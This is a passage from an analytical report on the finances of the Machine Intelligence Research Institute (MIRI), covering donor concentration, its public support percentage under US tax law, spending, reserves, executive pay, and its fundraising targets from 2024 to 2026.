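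The total for the anonymous investor in second place is also somewhat uncertain. In 2021 MIRI said this donor had given the $1.01 million in ether in 2017, but its current list of largest donors dates the donor's earlier gift to 2018 and attributes a 2017 gift to a different anonymous investor. Without the $1.01 million, the donor's total at the sale price would fall just below the $15.9 million MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy. MIRI still places the donor first, above Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's giving and Moskovitz's own gift together exceed the donor's total by a wide margin.

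MIRI has received roughly $78 million in gifts and grants since 2010, counting the yearly figures, the two gifts of early 2026 and SFF's match. The two largest sources in the table provided about half of this, and the four largest about two thirds. The remaining third came from the more than 4,800 other people and organisations in MIRI's records.

### The public support percentage

US tax law has its own measure of how widely a charity draws its support. A charity like MIRI must normally show that enough of its support comes from the public, or it risks becoming a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The calculation covers five years and has four steps:

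1. Add up contributions, leaving out "unusual grants", which are exceptionally large and unexpected gifts that would distort the result.
2. Add investment income such as interest and dividends. The sum is total support.
3. Subtract from the contributions whatever each donor gave above 2% of total support. The rest is public support. The cap does not apply to governments or to publicly supported charities.
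4. Divide public support by total support.

A charity passes if its result is at least one third. If the result is between 10% and one third, the charity can still qualify by showing from its circumstances that it seeks and attracts public support.

In 2011 MIRI told donors that it was running short of public support. A simple case shows how much small gifts could help. Suppose that one large donor gives *L*, many small donors together give *S*, and there is no other income. Everything from the small donors counts, but the large donor counts only up to 2% of the total, so the percentage is

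*S* / (*S* + *L*) + 2%

The charity reaches one third only if *S* is at least 31.3% of the total, so *L* can be at most about 2.19 times *S*. Each extra dollar from small donors lets the charity take up to $2.19 more from the large one. At the 10% threshold, *L* can be up to 11.5 times *S*. A small gift brought in no extra money by itself, but if the charity was close to the limit and a donor like Thiel was willing to give more, the gift could be worth two or three times its face value.

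By 2024 MIRI was well clear of the limit. In MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year, contributions for 2020 to 2024 came to $16,327,484 and investment income to $1,741,506, making total support $18,068,990. The cap was therefore about $361,380 per donor. Gifts above the cap came to $4,378,600, which left $11,948,884 in public support:

$11,948,884 / $18,068,990 = 66.13%

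The figure a year earlier was 74.27%. Both percentages are about twice what the law requires. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that MIRI had a broad base of donors.

Part of the explanation is in the column for 2021, where MIRI counted only $5,307,865 of its $25,771,321 in contributions. The omitted $20,463,456 is exactly the sum of Buterin's $4,378,159 gift and the MKR, which MIRI recorded at $16,085,297, so these two gifts must be the unusual grants. The return extract published by Intellispect, a website that compiles nonprofit data, is consistent with this and lists $20,584,938 of non-cash gifts in 2021.

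If MIRI had included the two gifts, total support would have been $38,532,446 and the cap $770,649. Assuming the two donors gave nothing else in the period, each would have added $770,649 to public support. Public support would then have been about 35% of the total, so MIRI would still have narrowly passed. The percentage would be slightly higher in practice, since the larger cap would also let more of other big donors' gifts count.

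MIRI also counted more of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award than the cap alone would have allowed. If the cap had applied to the whole award, with Delo treated as a separate donor, the two parts would have exceeded their limits by about $7 million. But MIRI subtracted only $4.4 million for all its donors combined. At least $2.6 million of the award must therefore have been exempt from the cap, most likely because it reached MIRI through a publicly supported charity. This commonly happens with donor-advised funds, where a donor puts money into an account at a public charity and recommends where it should go. The recipient can then treat the payment as a gift from that charity. MIRI's funders in 2021 included several such charities, among them Schwab Charitable and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

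The percentage is therefore a test of legal status and a weak guide to how much MIRI depended on its major donors. Over the same five years, Open Philanthropy's 2020 award and the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 made up about 77% of the contributions MIRI received.

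## Spending, reserves and the years without a fundraiser

MIRI received 91% of its 2020–2024 contributions in 2020 and 2021, then lived mainly on that money until the end of 2025. The table shows its income, spending and savings. The figures up to 2024 come from MIRI's tax returns, as extracted by ProPublica. Those for 2025 come from MIRI's audited accounts, where revenue also includes $410,584 in unrealised investment gains. The last column is year-end net assets divided by that year's expenses.

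| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets | Years of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 0.7 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 0.5 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 0.6 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 2.3 |
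| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | 1.4 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 3.6 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 2.4 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | 1.2 |
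| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | 4.4 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | 2.3 |
| 2025 (audit) | $2,289,956 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 | 1.6 |

### The years before 2010

MIRI took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, according to *SIAI*, a reader's review of the early returns. The reader thought MIRI ran a deficit in 2008 because it was spending a surplus from 2007. But MIRI's savings would not have covered a full year of spending at its current rate, and the reader suggested building up a year's reserves.

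The theft of $118,803 that MIRI reported for 2009 equalled more than two months of spending at the 2010 rate and more than a quarter of its net assets at the end of 2010. In 2011 MIRI was still trying to recover the money through legal action.

### How spending grew

MIRI's expenses doubled between 2010 and 2012, then fell by almost half in 2013, when it no longer ran the Singularity Summit or the rationality training. It also gained $698,130 from selling assets in 2012 and 2013, much of it probably from the sale of the Summit. With lower costs and this extra income, MIRI had enough to cover more than two years of expenses for the first time in the table.

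MIRI's spending tripled between 2013 and 2017, to $2.1 million, then peaked at $7.7 million in 2020. Wages made up just over half of the increase after 2017, growing from $1.2 million to $4.1 million. MIRI ran a deficit of $1.3 million in 2019 and roughly broke even in 2020, so its savings hardly grew while its costs more than doubled. At the end of 2020 it held more money than ever before, but only enough to cover 1.2 years of expenses.

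MIRI began to scale back its technical research in late 2020, and its spending fell to $5.3 million in 2022. The two large cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021 tripled its net assets to $29.6 million. Over the next three years, net assets fell by $14.4 million, to $15.2 million. Spending exceeded revenue by $13.4 million over that period, according to MIRI's tax returns. Unrealised investment losses in 2022, only partly recovered in 2023 and 2024, account for nearly all of the other $1 million.

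### What the money bought

According to its 2024 tax return, MIRI spent $4,895,175 on salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, or 75% of its expenses, and had 28 employees over the course of the year. In 2025 staff costs fell to 59% of expenses because MIRI spent heavily on its book. Payments to contractors doubled to $1.46 million and advertising rose from $250 to $350,309, while salaries fell by about $440,000.

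It is harder to say what donors got for this spending. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, pointed to the Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical research on how agents reason and act. The employee said the team had been a "slam dunk" at the time and that many of its ideas had become foundational. This is some evidence of value, but it comes from an insider and covers only part of MIRI's spending.

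The highest salaries rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the pay on MIRI's tax returns, without benefits.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $166,490 | $188,233 | $573,477 | $599,970 |
| Nate Soares | $129,916 | $166,575 | $206,615 | $236,614 |
| Malo Bourgon | $108,186 | $146,510 | $149,883 | $241,531 |
| Highest-paid other employee | $599,902 | $277,830 | $239,954 | $296,735 |

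Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, to almost exactly what MIRI had paid the programmer Edward Kmett in 2021. Yudkowsky's 2024 pay was about $412,000 higher than in 2022. That increase equals about 6% of MIRI's 2024 expenses and explains little of that year's $5 million deficit.

MIRI has described how it sets pay but does not seem to have explained this particular rise. According to its 2024 return, the board reviewed industry salary comparisons before agreeing on pay for officers and directors, and members with a conflict of interest took no part in the discussion or vote. Yudkowsky has said that he also received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly to give him enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. The gift did not come through MIRI, so the salary figures do not include it.

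Comparisons with other organisations are difficult because pay in the field is uneven. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* found that staff at AI safety and effective altruism organisations are "highly compensated, albeit inconsistently", with organisations of similar size paying different amounts for equivalent roles.

MIRI's tax data shows "executive compensation" rising from $1.3 million in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2024, mostly because MIRI moved people into that category from other wages. Other wages fell by $1.6 million, and the total rose by only 4%.

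The 2024 return also lists unusually large "other compensation" for two researchers, $222,834 for Scott Garrabrant and $132,111 for Abram Demski. Together these exceed the $310,624 that MIRI recorded in benefits for its entire staff, so either MIRI recorded some of this money under another heading or the estimates on the return are wrong.

### The rule of two years' reserves

MIRI (2024) said it generally aims to hold at least two years of reserves. A year later, MIRI explained that this lets it hire and start long projects with more confidence, and gives it more freedom over when to raise money. This aim may be fairly recent, since MIRI planned around twelve months' runway in 2015 and eighteen in 2017.

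By the simple measure in the first table, MIRI held at least two years of expenses at the end of eight of the sixteen years. The figure was 1.2 years in 2020, 4.4 in 2021 and 2.3 in 2024.

This measure is based on past spending, though, so it overstates how long reserves will last when an organisation is growing. At the end of 2018 MIRI had enough to cover 2.4 years of expenses at that year's rate, but spending rose so fast in 2019 and 2020 that the money would have lasted only about 1.4 years without new income. After 2020 spending fell, so the reserves shown in the table as 1.2 years would have lasted 1.5.

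Despite the restrictions on the 2021 money, MIRI had more than enough available to cover its spending in the next two years. About $13.6 million of its net assets at the end of 2021 was time-restricted, but it had another $16 million it could use, and $2.5 million more became available each year. That gave it about $21 million for 2022 and 2023, when it spent $12.2 million.

By the auditors' measure, MIRI had only $8.7 million available within a year at the end of 2024, or 1.3 years of expenses. That figure excludes the time-restricted money that MIRI was able to release in 2025.

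The reserves also depend on financial markets. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $12.6 million in investments and $2.2 million in cash. Its unrealised losses in 2022 were $2.4 million, enough to pay for more than five months of that year's work. A reserve of exactly two years could therefore fall well below the target without MIRI spending anything extra.

### Why MIRI stopped holding fundraisers

MIRI said it went without a formal fundraiser after 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021, and because its research programme was smaller while it reconsidered its strategy. The table supports this explanation from 2021 onwards. In 2020 MIRI had little more than a year's expenses in reserve, but it had received a very large award from Open Philanthropy.

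MIRI planned to return to fundraising in 2024, expecting its reserves to cover less than two years of spending by then. It dropped the plan late that year, saying it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It expected to end the year with $16 million and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and estimated that the money would last just over two years.

The investment returns were large, at $1.4 million after fees, or more than a fifth of the year's expenses. The savings on spending are harder to confirm because MIRI spent well above its forecast. It ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets, less than the $16 million it had expected. Given what it spent in 2025 and budgeted for 2026, that was enough for slightly under two years, so the decision did not leave it short of money.

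By waiting to run a campaign, however, MIRI learned little about whether its past funders would support its new work. In its 2024 update, it invited donations and expressions of interest as an early test, but set no target. Contributions that year were the lowest in the table, and $310,000 was restricted, apparently for the AI Impacts project. That left about $286,000 for MIRI's general use, although some donors who responded to the update may have given in early 2025.

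### The gap between forecast and spending in 2024

Late in 2024, MIRI forecast $5.6 million for the year, but its tax return shows $6.5 million. An error of about $0.9 million is surprising that late in the year. MIRI does not seem to have explained it, but its accounts suggest a likely cause.

Of the $3,066,425 that MIRI released from donors' restrictions in 2024, $2.5 million came from the 2021 gift and $5,400 was for the AI safety retraining programme. The rest must have been for AI Impacts:

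$3,066,425 − $2,500,000 − $5,400 = $561,025

If MIRI left this project out of its forecast, that would explain about 62% of the gap.

Something similar happened in 2025. That December, MIRI expected to have spent $7.1 million for the year, but the audited figure was $7.66 million. It released $325,354 during the year from funds for AI Impacts and another research project, equal to 59% of the difference. Depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment and office improvements, added $142,947 to expenses but used no cash. Together, these account for all but about $87,000 of the gap.

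MIRI's forecasts therefore probably covered its own cash spending and left out some costs that appear in its accounts. But MIRI compared the forecasts with its expenses in earlier years, and those expense figures match the totals in its accounts, so this explanation would mean that MIRI was comparing two different measures. The explanation would also leave about $0.3 million unexplained in 2024.

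### The target for 2025

MIRI applied its two-year rule directly when it returned to fundraising in December 2025. MIRI had a median budget of $8 million for 2026 and expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more:

2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

The budget allowed about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Roughly two thirds of the total was for people. The budget included between $0.6 million and $1 million for new staff, enough for perhaps three to six people at MIRI's average cost per employee in 2024.

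The stretch target of $10 million follows from the same rule. Added to the $10 million in hand, it would have given MIRI $20 million, enough for two years at $10 million a year, which is near the upper end of its projections. Each extra $1 million of planned yearly spending adds $2 million to the target. If MIRI had planned to keep spending at its actual 2025 level, it would have needed about $5.3 million.

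The estimate of $10 million in hand was about right. That amount plus the $1.8 million that donors gave in the campaign makes $11.8 million, close to the $11.95 million in available financial assets that MIRI reported for the end of the year.

### After the gifts of early 2026

MIRI fell short of its target but then received $12.9 million from two donors. In announcing the gifts, MIRI said that together with the fundraiser they had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Starting from the expected $10 million, the sum is

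$10M + $3.4M + $2.9M + $10M = $26.3M

This is about 2.6 times the starting figure, so "roughly tripled" is a generous rounding. The audited figures give almost the same total. The available assets at the end of 2025, plus the two gifts and the $1.6 million match, which MIRI probably recorded in 2026, come to about $26.5 million. Neither total subtracts what MIRI spent in early 2026.

Without further income, $26.3 million would last about 3.3 years from the start of 2026 at $8 million a year, or 2.6 years at $10 million. But MIRI's rule would require it to raise money much sooner, when its reserves fell below two years of spending. At $8 million a year, that would happen around April 2027. At $10 million a year, the threshold would be $20 million, and reserves would fall below it in August 2026. New donations and investment gains would push both dates back.

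MIRI said the gifts would let it hire with more confidence and carry out ambitious plans. Before the fundraiser, it had about seven people in communications and did not know whether it could afford to add one or two people or many more. The planned work included following AI news, measuring which arguments worked, and keeping up relationships with allies.

MIRI does not seem to have published staff numbers or spending for 2026, so the effect on hiring is unclear. Its updates describe new work, including AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and policy memos on subjects such as China's willingness to cooperate on AI governance. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies of its book. AI StopWatch fits the plan to follow AI news more closely, but MIRI might have started it with existing staff.
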